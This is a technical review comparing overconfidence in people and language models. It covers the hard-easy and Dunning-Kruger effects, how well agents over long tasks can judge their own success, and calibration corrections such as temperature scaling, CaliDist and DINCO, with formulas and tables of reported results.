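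Even perfect calibration doesn't remove the hard-easy effect. A judge who knows that her evidence is noisy can move her confidence towards the average until the answers she gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The spread of her confidence then narrows to $\rho$ times that of $t$, and the slope in the left-hand formula becomes $\rho^2$.

| Chance of being right | Mean confidence, noisy judge | Mean confidence, calibrated judge |
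|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 68% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 87% | 82% |

The calibrated judge has the larger hard-easy effect. She can't tell exactly how hard each question is, so she gives hard questions too much confidence and easy ones too little. To reduce the effect without losing calibration, she would need better information about difficulty.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives a general condition. Let $d$ be the proportion of right answers on a test and $f$ now the mean confidence on that test. Across tests, the effect appears exactly when

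$$\text{sd}(f)\,\text{corr}(d,f) < \text{sd}(d)$$

which means that confidence rises by less than one point, on average, for each extra point of accuracy. A student who rushes through an experiment and picks confidence ratings at random meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. So does someone who knows the exact chance of every answer being right. On ten questions with a 75% chance each, that person will sometimes get nine right and look underconfident, and sometimes get six right and look overconfident.

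Judges between these extremes nearly always meet the condition too. In Merkle's main examples of two-choice tests, the hard-easy effect is guaranteed if the variance of the error in stated confidence is below about 0.15, and estimates for people are between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use the presence of the effect to choose between theories of confidence.

The response scale can add to the effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that on a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets every answer right can't be overconfident and someone who gets half right can't be underconfident. A person who chose confidence levels at random from this scale would average 75% confidence on every test, so they would switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at 75% accuracy. That is about where Lichtenstein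 and Fischhoff found the switch in 1977.

Michael and colleagues favour the noisy-signal explanation for models as well as people. Their LifeEval test rules out some of the simpler versions. It compares confidence with calculated probabilities instead of counts of right answers, so chance variation in those counts can't create the effect. The limits of the probability scale can't explain much of it either. If the models' estimates had centred on the actual probability of 9.6% on the hardest questions, with errors as large as the upper estimate for people, cutting off values below zero would have raised their average only to about 13%. Their average stated confidence was 34%. The remaining effect is that confidence responds too little to difficulty, which could have many causes.

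Symmetric noise also can't explain overconfidence across a whole set of questions, because it leaves average confidence unchanged. Overall overconfidence requires either a real bias or an unusual set of questions.

### Which questions people and models get

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that overconfidence and several other supposed errors of reasoning do not violate probability theory. Part of his argument is that the choice of questions can make a calibrated person appear overconfident. Suppose a woman judges which of two cities is larger by picking the one she has heard of. This works for 80% of all pairs, and she is 80% confident in each answer, so she is calibrated. If a researcher writes a quiz in which the rule fails for half the pairs, she gets 50% right and appears overconfident by 30 points, although she reasons the same way.

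Critics replied that representative sets of questions reduce overconfidence only because the questions are easier, and they found overconfidence with harder representative sets. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that difficulty did not fully explain the difference in overconfidence between selected and representative sets. The hard-easy effect nearly disappeared once they corrected for the ends of the confidence scale and for luck in the number of right answers. They found very little support for a bias in how people process information, at least on this kind of question.

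The dispute did not end there. Harvey (1997) notes that some overconfidence remains with representative questions, and that researchers who call it a regression effect seem to mean something different by the word. In 2000, *Psychological Review* published a critique of Erev and colleagues under the title *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*

Item selection matters at least as much for models. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam were chosen because leading models got them wrong, so the exam resembles a quiz made of city pairs that break the rule. A random sample of real requests would better show how overconfident a model is on the questions people normally ask.

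Gigerenzer also distinguishes confidence in a single answer from an estimate of how many answers are right, and argues that errors can disappear when researchers respect this distinction. Data from Xu and colleagues allow a rough test in models, which either stated their confidence in each answer or answered ten questions and estimated how many they had got right. Across nine sets of science questions, asking for a count lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) clearly for GPT-4o, from 23.2 to 17.9 points, and slightly for Llama, from 27.0 to 24.7, but raised it for Claude, from 33.2 to 38.7. These averages are calculated from the individual scores because the study's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped.

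### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The Dunning-Kruger effect raises a similar problem, but with differences between people rather than between questions. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. They argued that recognizing poor performance takes the same skills as doing the task well.

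Much of this pattern would appear even if nobody had any insight into their own ability. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, who average between the 12th and 13th percentiles, would overestimate themselves by about 52 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. Krueger and Mueller proposed an explanation like this in 2002, combining regression to the mean with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average.

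However, a constant guess can't explain everything. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sanchez and Dunning suggesting that people with intermediate knowledge may be the most overconfident. If everyone guessed the same percentile, the least knowledgeable people would be the most overconfident instead.

Other explanations can also produce several patterns at once. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015) had people play a double-or-quits game that became steadily harder. On average, the players became overconfident faster than they learned their true ability. The researchers' model assumes that players update their beliefs sensibly but are short-sighted, unsure of their ability and poor at distinguishing levels of difficulty. It produces both the hard-easy and the Dunning-Kruger effects.

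Comparisons between models have the same weakness. The weakest models in Chhikara's tests were the most overconfident, but that would happen even if every model gave 80% confidence on every answer. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* also finds that weaker models are more overconfident, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that they lack a special self-assessment skill.

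### Where the analogy has some support

Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human habits of expressing confidence. Rounding is the clearest example. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the chat models' confidence ratings were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. A model that chose whole percentages with no preference for round numbers would give multiples of 5% about 20% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 rounded every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time.

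Rounding shows more about how models write numbers than about why they are overconfident. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a rating by at most 2.5 points, far less than the 25-point gap on the hardest LifeEval questions. The models that rounded least also had the smallest hard-easy effects, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, often seemed to have memorized the life tables, which would have given them exact figures.

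Confidence may also arise in similar ways in people and models. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares the agreement method for models with Koriat's 2012 theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. But with models, researchers usually do the sampling and counting themselves. The method's success shows that the samples contain information about accuracy, but not that the model uses this information when it writes "90%".

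Considering alternatives seems to help both people and models, though the evidence for people is weaker than it first appeared. Koriat and colleagues found that people became less overconfident when they listed reasons against their answers, but Sieck (2007) notes that later researchers had trouble replicating this. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Walters and colleagues emphasize missing information instead, and Michael and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people become less overconfident when they think about what they don't know.

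Michael and colleagues see a striking parallel in reasoning models, which are better calibrated and often try alternatives before they answer. But the same remedy can work on two problems with different causes, and these models may be better calibrated for some other reason. A more direct test would compare one model's calibration after two equally long chains of reasoning, one that considers alternatives and one that only elaborates the chosen answer.

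### Where it breaks down

Tsai and colleagues attribute their results to people's limited ability to use information. Working memory, which holds only a few items at once, is a well-established candidate for this limit, but language models have no established equivalent. Added text can take attention away from the question, as Wang and colleagues proposed for image models, but a shift in attention weights isn't the same as being unable to hold several facts in mind.

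The effect of long irrelevant inputs is even harder to explain by analogy with people. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, Qwen3-32B became more confident in identical reasoning when it followed text that the model mostly ignored or called irrelevant. Someone who becomes more confident after reading a useful case history may be overestimating how well she used it, but that explanation doesn't work for a model that makes no apparent use of the text. A failure to consider alternatives can't explain the rise either, because the reasoning stayed the same.

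The pressures that shape confidence also differ. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may seldom express uncertainty because developers tune them towards answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that don't express doubt. People also face social pressure to sound sure, so this difference is partly one of degree. But people live with the consequences of their mistakes, while training may directly reward a model for sounding confident.

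Role-playing shows another difference between models and people. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as people of different races, genders and ages, the models' accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence followed stereotypes. They were more confident when answering as an Asian person than as a person of another race, and less confident as a woman than as a person of another gender. This supports the idea that models learn from human text, where they would find these stereotypes. It also suggests that stated confidence is partly an imitation of how a certain kind of person would talk, which fits poorly with any account of how people monitor their own knowledge.

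People and models may also differ in how much their confidence changes with difficulty. Xu and colleagues conclude that models respond less than people and suggest that a different mechanism is at work. They compared their models with human data from Moore and Healy's *Trouble With Overconfidence*, but the original questions were unavailable, so the models answered different ones. Other data suggest that models respond more than people. In the 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the range of people's confidence was about 0.43 times the range of their accuracy, while the corresponding slope for models on LifeEval was 0.56. The tasks and scales differ too much for either comparison to be conclusive.

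The meaning of "overconfidence" can differ between studies. Moore and Healy distinguish between thinking you did better than you did, thinking you are better than others, and being too sure that you know the truth. Michael and colleagues point out that asking for confidence in a single answer can't separate overestimating how well you did from being too sure that you know the truth. A person and a model could therefore get the same score for different reasons.

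Researchers also disagree about whether models monitor their own knowledge at all. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys some studies that find signs of self-monitoring and others that conclude models are still far from giving useful confidence judgements. It also finds no agreed definition of metacognition (the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking) for models.

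### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good experiment would give people and models the same questions and confidence scale, and would measure difficulty without using either group's answers. It would also separate random error from bias and test a proposed cause directly.

Asking each question several times and averaging the confidence ratings would reduce random error. Suppose the average chance of being right is 75%, and the true chances and the errors in stated confidence each have a variance of 0.02. Answers given 95% confidence would then be right about 85% of the time. Averaging ten independent ratings of each answer would cut the error variance to 0.002, and answers with an average rating of 95% would be right about 93% of the time. Any overconfidence that remained after averaging would need another explanation. People would have to give their ratings in sessions far enough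 apart to forget the earlier ones, and models would have to produce theirs with some randomness. Averaging can't fix ratings that hardly change, such as Claude Haiku 3's on LifeEval.

This still wouldn't identify the cause of the remaining bias. To test the explanation by Tsai and colleagues, researchers could have people and models predict the same sports results with few or many extra facts, some useful and others plainly irrelevant. Both groups would first label each fact as useful or irrelevant. If both overestimate how much information they can use, their confidence should rise faster than their accuracy as useful facts are added, but not as irrelevant ones are. A summary that makes the useful facts easier to combine should narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy in both groups. If a model became just as overconfident after facts it had labelled irrelevant, this explanation would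 fail for that model, even if its scores exactly matched a person's.

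## Can an agent judge its own success over many steps?

An agent usually can't judge its own success until its work is nearly finished. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a shell command, and reads the result before choosing the next one. In recent tests, agents' estimates of their own success were mostly far too high, and estimates made midway through a run barely distinguished the runs that would succeed from those that would fail.

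During a long task, an agent's input grows with every action and result, much of that text turns out to be irrelevant, and the instructions may leave out something important. A pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search, which return noisy results, systematically make agents overconfident. Mistakes also carry forward, so a wrong edit at step 5 is still in the history, and perhaps in the files, at step 30.

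### Being right at each step

An agent can report step confidence, its estimate of the chance that the current action is right, and task confidence, its estimate of the chance that the whole run will succeed. Well-calibrated step confidence doesn't guarantee well-calibrated task confidence.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

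$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

An agent that reports 98% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated about its steps, yet it fails nearly two-thirds of its tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing the task falls to $s$ after about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

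steps. At 98% per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 34 steps. At 99% it takes 69 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, that their accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Without independence, an agent whose 98% confidence in each of 50 steps is perfectly calibrated could succeed in anywhere from none to 98% of its runs. The success rate is 98% if the same 2% of runs fail at every step, perhaps because the agent misread the instructions, and zero if each step fails in a different 2% of runs.

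The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities. Let $q_t$ be the chance that step $t$ is right when every earlier step was right. Then

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that multiplying the success probabilities of each step underestimates an agent's chance of overall success when getting the earlier steps right makes the next step more likely to be right.

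Sinha and colleagues' own experiment suggests why this would happen. They gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the lower the accuracy was at turn 100. Larger models were just as susceptible, but reasoning models largely avoided the problem.

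### Mistakes and repairs in a simulated house

Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps per run. They counted a step as right if it left the agent no further from its goal, according to a built-in planner. Qwen3.5-9B got roughly 96% of its steps right. Multiplying together its accuracies at all 50 steps gives a 14% chance of getting every step right, but the actual figure was 27%.

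The task success rate was 51%, which differs from both numbers because successful runs usually end well before step 50. The published rates imply that about 22% of the runs without a wrong step still failed. A step that makes no progress counts as right, so an agent can use up its 50 steps and fail without taking a wrong one.

Agents often recovered from their mistakes but still usually failed the task. In 60% of runs with a mistake, Qwen later got as close to the goal as it had been before the first mistake, but only 10% of all runs with a mistake succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the damage. Harder tasks could also cause both more mistakes and more failures, so the mistakes may not explain the whole difference. Qwen's confidence in its first mistaken action averaged 86%.

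In the same runs, step confidence was too low throughout, by 23 points over the first ten steps and 31 over the last ten. Task confidence was 12 points too low over the first ten steps but 42 points too high over the last ten.

Much of the late overconfidence arises because easy tasks finish early. Most runs still going at step 45 will fail, so an agent should lower its estimate of success as time passes. A simple formula using only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated task confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, meaning the agent tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

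Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, was also more overconfident late in a run. When it answered HotpotQA questions with a search tool, it was overconfident by 25 points in early steps and by 61 points in later ones. Its runs averaged under three steps, and only 13 estimates came from the later steps.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step is an unreliable way to estimate confidence in the whole task, because the errors multiply too. When Lin and colleagues tried this on chains of four independent questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single questions to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

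### Halfway through a web search

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested how early in a long run an agent's confidence can predict failure. The study used five open-weight models: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Its 646 questions came from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web), BrowseComp's Chinese counterpart, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt.

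| | Halfway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Success rate | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both points, ECE equaled the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident in every confidence bin. ECE was lower at the end because the agents had become less confident.

The 46-point gap probably exaggerates how wrong the agents were about the task, because the main prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information. An agent could correctly give a search a 77% chance of being useful and still have only a 31% chance of answering the question. Li and colleagues also tested one model with two prompts that asked about the final answer, and its confidence again predicted success poorly until near the end. The finding about timing is therefore better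 supported than the size of the gap.

No measure gave a good early warning. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities all had average AUROCs of 0.60 or less, and combining them didn't help. Even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70.

Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% after a new combination of search terms led to the right man. The early doubts were about searches it later abandoned. At least 87% of BrowseComp runs contained a switch, and the average run had 8.5.

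For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49–0.57 just before the last switch to 0.74–0.82 five steps after it, depending on question difficulty. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the later steps are also closer to the end of the run. An agent also can't know during a run which switch will be its last.

Halfway through a task, confidence was more useful on command-line tasks than on the research questions. GLM-4.7's AUROC at that point was 0.72 on the command-line tasks, compared with 0.59 on the research questions. Agents also switched less often on command-line tasks. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, which makes it harder to abandon an approach and start again.

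### Forecasts before, during and after coding

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that need substantial changes to several files. They asked a separate copy of each model to estimate the chance of success at different stages. The copy could read the code but not run it.

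| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

All three models became less confident during the run, and Claude ended up underconfident. But the drop was a poor warning sign, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones (for Claude, 46 points compared with 38). The doubt also disappeared when a copy of the model reviewed the finished patch.

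AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.64 at every stage in the table. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, small differences between stages could easily be due to chance. The AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches are far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found at the end of a search. One possible reason is that Kaddour and colleagues did not let the reviewing model run code, whereas an agent finishing its own search has seen the results of its actions.

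### Separating foresight from difficulty and depth

An agent's confidence can predict success even if the agent can't tell how its current attempt is going. It may be more confident on easy tasks, where it succeeds more often. Failed runs also tend to last longer, so any score that falls as a run goes on will be lower on average in failed runs.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) separates these effects by calculating AUROC in four ways. All four compare confidence with the run's eventual outcome, but they differ in which steps they compare. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld before and after four versions of a training method. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each run, and the last uses all steps.

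| Comparison | What it isolates | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | Nothing: difficulty, depth and foresight are mixed | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Recognizing which tasks are hard | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Different attempts at the same task | Foresight about the attempt, with some effect of depth | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
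| The same step number in different attempts at the same task | Foresight about the attempt | Not given | Changed by −0.03 to +0.05 |

The agent attempted each training task six times and reported its confidence $c$ in eventual success at every step. At the end of each attempt, the outcome $y$ was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each step earned a reward of $1-(c-y)^2$, along with smaller terms for format and for the spread of the scores. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected value of the main reward is

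$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

which is highest when $c = p$. Unlike a reward for right answers alone, it therefore favours honest probabilities.

Training cut ECE over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while task success stayed at about 20%. Training that rewarded only the correct format left ECE at 0.43, so the calibration reward made the difference. But much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. (This is lower than the success rate because failed runs contain more steps.)

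The agent also learned to recognize earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, AUROC across all runs rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Hathidara found no clear improvement in telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so the test could have missed a small gain.

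In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, training did improve the agent's ability to predict, early in a run, which attempts at a task would succeed. AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over the whole run.

Hathidara also compared stated confidence with token probabilities before and after training on recorded runs. The average spread of the token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments before training, but stated confidence predicted it better in all three afterward. In two of the environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained confidence.

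### Calibrators that use the whole run

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate program to estimate its success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then combines the features $x$ into a probability:

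$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

It learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from runs with known outcomes. The best version keeps only the most useful features. The table compares it with stated confidence and the average token probability of the last step. "Rescaled" means the researchers adjusted the token probabilities with one fitted number, which makes them more or less extreme.

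| Measure | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam ECE | Humanity's Last Exam AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step token probability | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Whole-run calibrator | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

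The calibrator ranked runs better than the last-step token probability did on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.09. Its largest improvement was in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, but it had trained on other runs from the same exam, so it could have learned how rarely the agent succeeds there.

A transfer test suggests that this explains much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It separated successes from failures about as well as a calibrator trained on the exam itself, with an AUROC of 0.645, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031.

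Training on a wider range of tasks helped. A calibrator trained on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks it had not seen, compared with 0.382 for last-step token probability. It was also slightly better calibrated than one trained on GAIA (ECE 0.142), though it was worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones (AUROC 0.647 against 0.686).

### Signals inside the model

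In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. One of their calibrators measures how much the activations change between stages of a run, such as from reasoning to action. The other averages the activations at the end of each action and learns which patterns go with success. They tested both on command-line, database and Python tasks, using three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, and limited each run to ten turns. The table shows plain averages over the nine combinations of model and task.

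| Basis of the calibrator | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.036 | 0.220 | 0.554 |
| Whole-run features of Zhang and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.697 |
| Changes in activations | 0.056 | 0.201 | 0.697 |
| Activations at each action | 0.042 | 0.179 | 0.761 |

Average token probability had the lowest ECE but hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones.

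Mammen and colleagues conclude that internal signals consistently beat the alternatives, but this holds mainly for the activations at each action. Changes in activations did no better on average than Zhang and colleagues' features, which need only token probabilities. In four of the nine combinations, changes in activations ranked runs less accurately than those features did.

The researchers recorded only one run per task for each model, so their results can't show whether the activations indicate that an attempt is going badly or just that the task is hard. Both internal calibrators also summarize a complete run, so their scores don't show how well they would work as an early warning.

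### Varying the load while keeping the task fixed

None of these studies of confidence over whole runs varied distractors, length or ambiguity while holding the task fixed. Long runs were usually long because the agent was struggling, which makes the effect of length hard to separate from that of difficulty. Lin et al. and Hathidara repeated the same tasks, but the attempts differed only in what the agent happened to do. Sinha et al. did vary the number of turns and the errors in the history on a fixed task, but measured accuracy, not confidence.

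Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent several versions of the same tasks and running each version several times. One version could mix irrelevant results into the tool output, another could add old conversation to the history without adding any work, and a third could leave one necessary detail out of the instructions. The agent would report how confident it is of completing the task at the same steps in every version, and the researchers would compare that confidence with the version's success rate. For the unclear instructions, they would also have to record in advance what the user wanted.

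## Which corrections work when inputs get harder?

A correction fitted on easy or clean inputs usually stops working when harder inputs lower accuracy but leave the model's raw confidence unchanged. Methods that probe the model separately on each question could do better, but researchers have mostly tested them on clean inputs. Training has produced the best results on harder inputs so far, though trained models still become overconfident when questions are much harder than those in their training data.

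### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for token probabilities is temperature scaling. A model gives each possible answer $y$ a raw score $z_y$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$P_T(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence. For a single confidence score $c$, the equivalent is to divide the log-odds:

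$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on clean questions and gets 75% right. Its odds are 9 to 1, and a temperature of $T=2$ turns them into 3 to 1, which is 75%. If irrelevant text then lowers accuracy to 55% while raw confidence stays at 90%, the corrected confidence is still 75%, so the model is overconfident by the full 20 points of accuracy it lost. The right $T$ would now be about 11. Any other formula that uses only the raw score has the same problem, because the same score always produces the same result.

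Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a general version of this. If corrected confidence has the right average on the old inputs, then on the new ones

$$\text{calibration error} \;\ge\; |\Delta\,\text{accuracy}| - |\Delta\,\text{mean corrected confidence}|$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 20 points, but even a value of zero would not guarantee accurate confidence scores. Suppose half the answers get 25% confidence and half get 75%, and both scores are accurate on the old task. On a new task, the low-scoring answers could be right 75% of the time and the high-scoring ones 25%. Overall accuracy and mean confidence would both still be 50%, but every score would be off by 50 points.

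Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, any method that uses only unlabelled examples of the new inputs can have a calibration error of at least 25 percentage points. Reweighting the old labelled examples to resemble the new ones works if the model's chance of answering a given input correctly stays the same and the old data covers the new inputs. The second condition fails when the old data contains only clean questions and the new questions have 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front of them.

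Afrin and Shihab also tested corrections fitted on one task and applied to another, using eight tasks and thirteen models that judge whether another model's answers are right. A two-parameter variant of temperature scaling, fitted on the old task, had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The difference in accuracy between tasks was a poor warning sign, with a correlation of 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). A formal test based on the bound above had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure, even with 1,024 labelled examples. The rates are uncertain because each task had only 40 questions. Still, a few labels from the new task seem more useful for fitting a new correction than for checking the old one.

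Other studies found similar failures. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence on data unlike its training data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction based on token probabilities. It was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when transferred from one kind of mathematics problem to another. Similarly, the agent calibrator kept its ranking but lost its calibration on Humanity's Last Exam.

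Temperature scaling also handles ambiguity poorly, because researchers usually fit it to one correct label per item. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this left a calibration gap in all nine of its setups when people disagreed about the label. Its largest language model had only 340 million parameters, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

Rescaling a single confidence score cannot restore its lost ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. When misleading passages push AUROC down to 0.5, rescaling can at best assign every answer a confidence close to the average accuracy.

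### CaliDist

*CaliDist* adjusts each answer separately by trying to get the model to change it. The method is for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another.

First, the model chooses a label $\hat y$ with confidence $p$. A program then writes one or more distractors for every label the model did not choose. A distractor can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be...?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the item itself. The model answers again with each of the $k$ distractors, giving labels $\tilde y_j$ with confidences $p'_j$. Two numbers summarize how it reacted:

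$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \ne \hat y]\,p'_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p'_j\Bigr|$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of changed answers, weighted by confidence, and $\delta$ is how far average confidence moved. They combine into a reliability score, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 10:

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Finally, the program multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1:

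$$c' = \frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

The method sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimize the Brier score on 200 labelled examples from the task. The table shows three invented cases from the paper, all with an original confidence of 90%, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and no rescaling of $\lambda$.

| Reaction to the distractors | $\mu$ | $\delta$ | $\lambda$ | Factor | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
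| Changes its answers, stays confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Mostly keeps its answer, loses confidence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 41% |
| Mostly keeps both | 0.05 | 0 | Very large | 1 | 90% |

*CaliDist* reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 23% to 7% on average across seven classification tasks and six models, though the two proprietary models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were tested on only three of the tasks. Most of the improvement was in token-level confidence. With assertions as distractors, the six models' average ECE fell from about 22% to 4% for token-level confidence, but only from 16% to 11% for stated confidence. ECE hardly changed for the proprietary models' stated confidence.

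Much of this improvement seems to come from lowering confidence generally. On a set of scientific sentence pairs, Qwen3 8B was almost certain of every answer and got about 61% right. Assigning 61% confidence to every answer would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.237. CaliDist's Brier scores were only slightly better, between 0.226 and 0.234. But it ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, raising Qwen's AUROC by 4 to 10 points on the four datasets for which the paper reports it, so the distractors provide some information about individual answers.

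The comparison with temperature scaling is less informative than it seems, because the temperature was probably fitted poorly. Temperature scaling lowered Qwen's average ECE only from 26% to 24%, but a high enough temperature can lower confidence to one divided by the number of options.

CaliDist can't correct underconfidence, because it never raises a confidence score. Gemini got about 90% of one sentence-completion task right, but its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 22.6%, apparently because the confidence was too low. CaliDist left the ECE unchanged with all three kinds of distractor.

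### DINCO

In DINCO, the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, the word "distractor" has a different meaning. It refers to an alternative answer that the model itself generates. Models often give high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. A model with no information about someone might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

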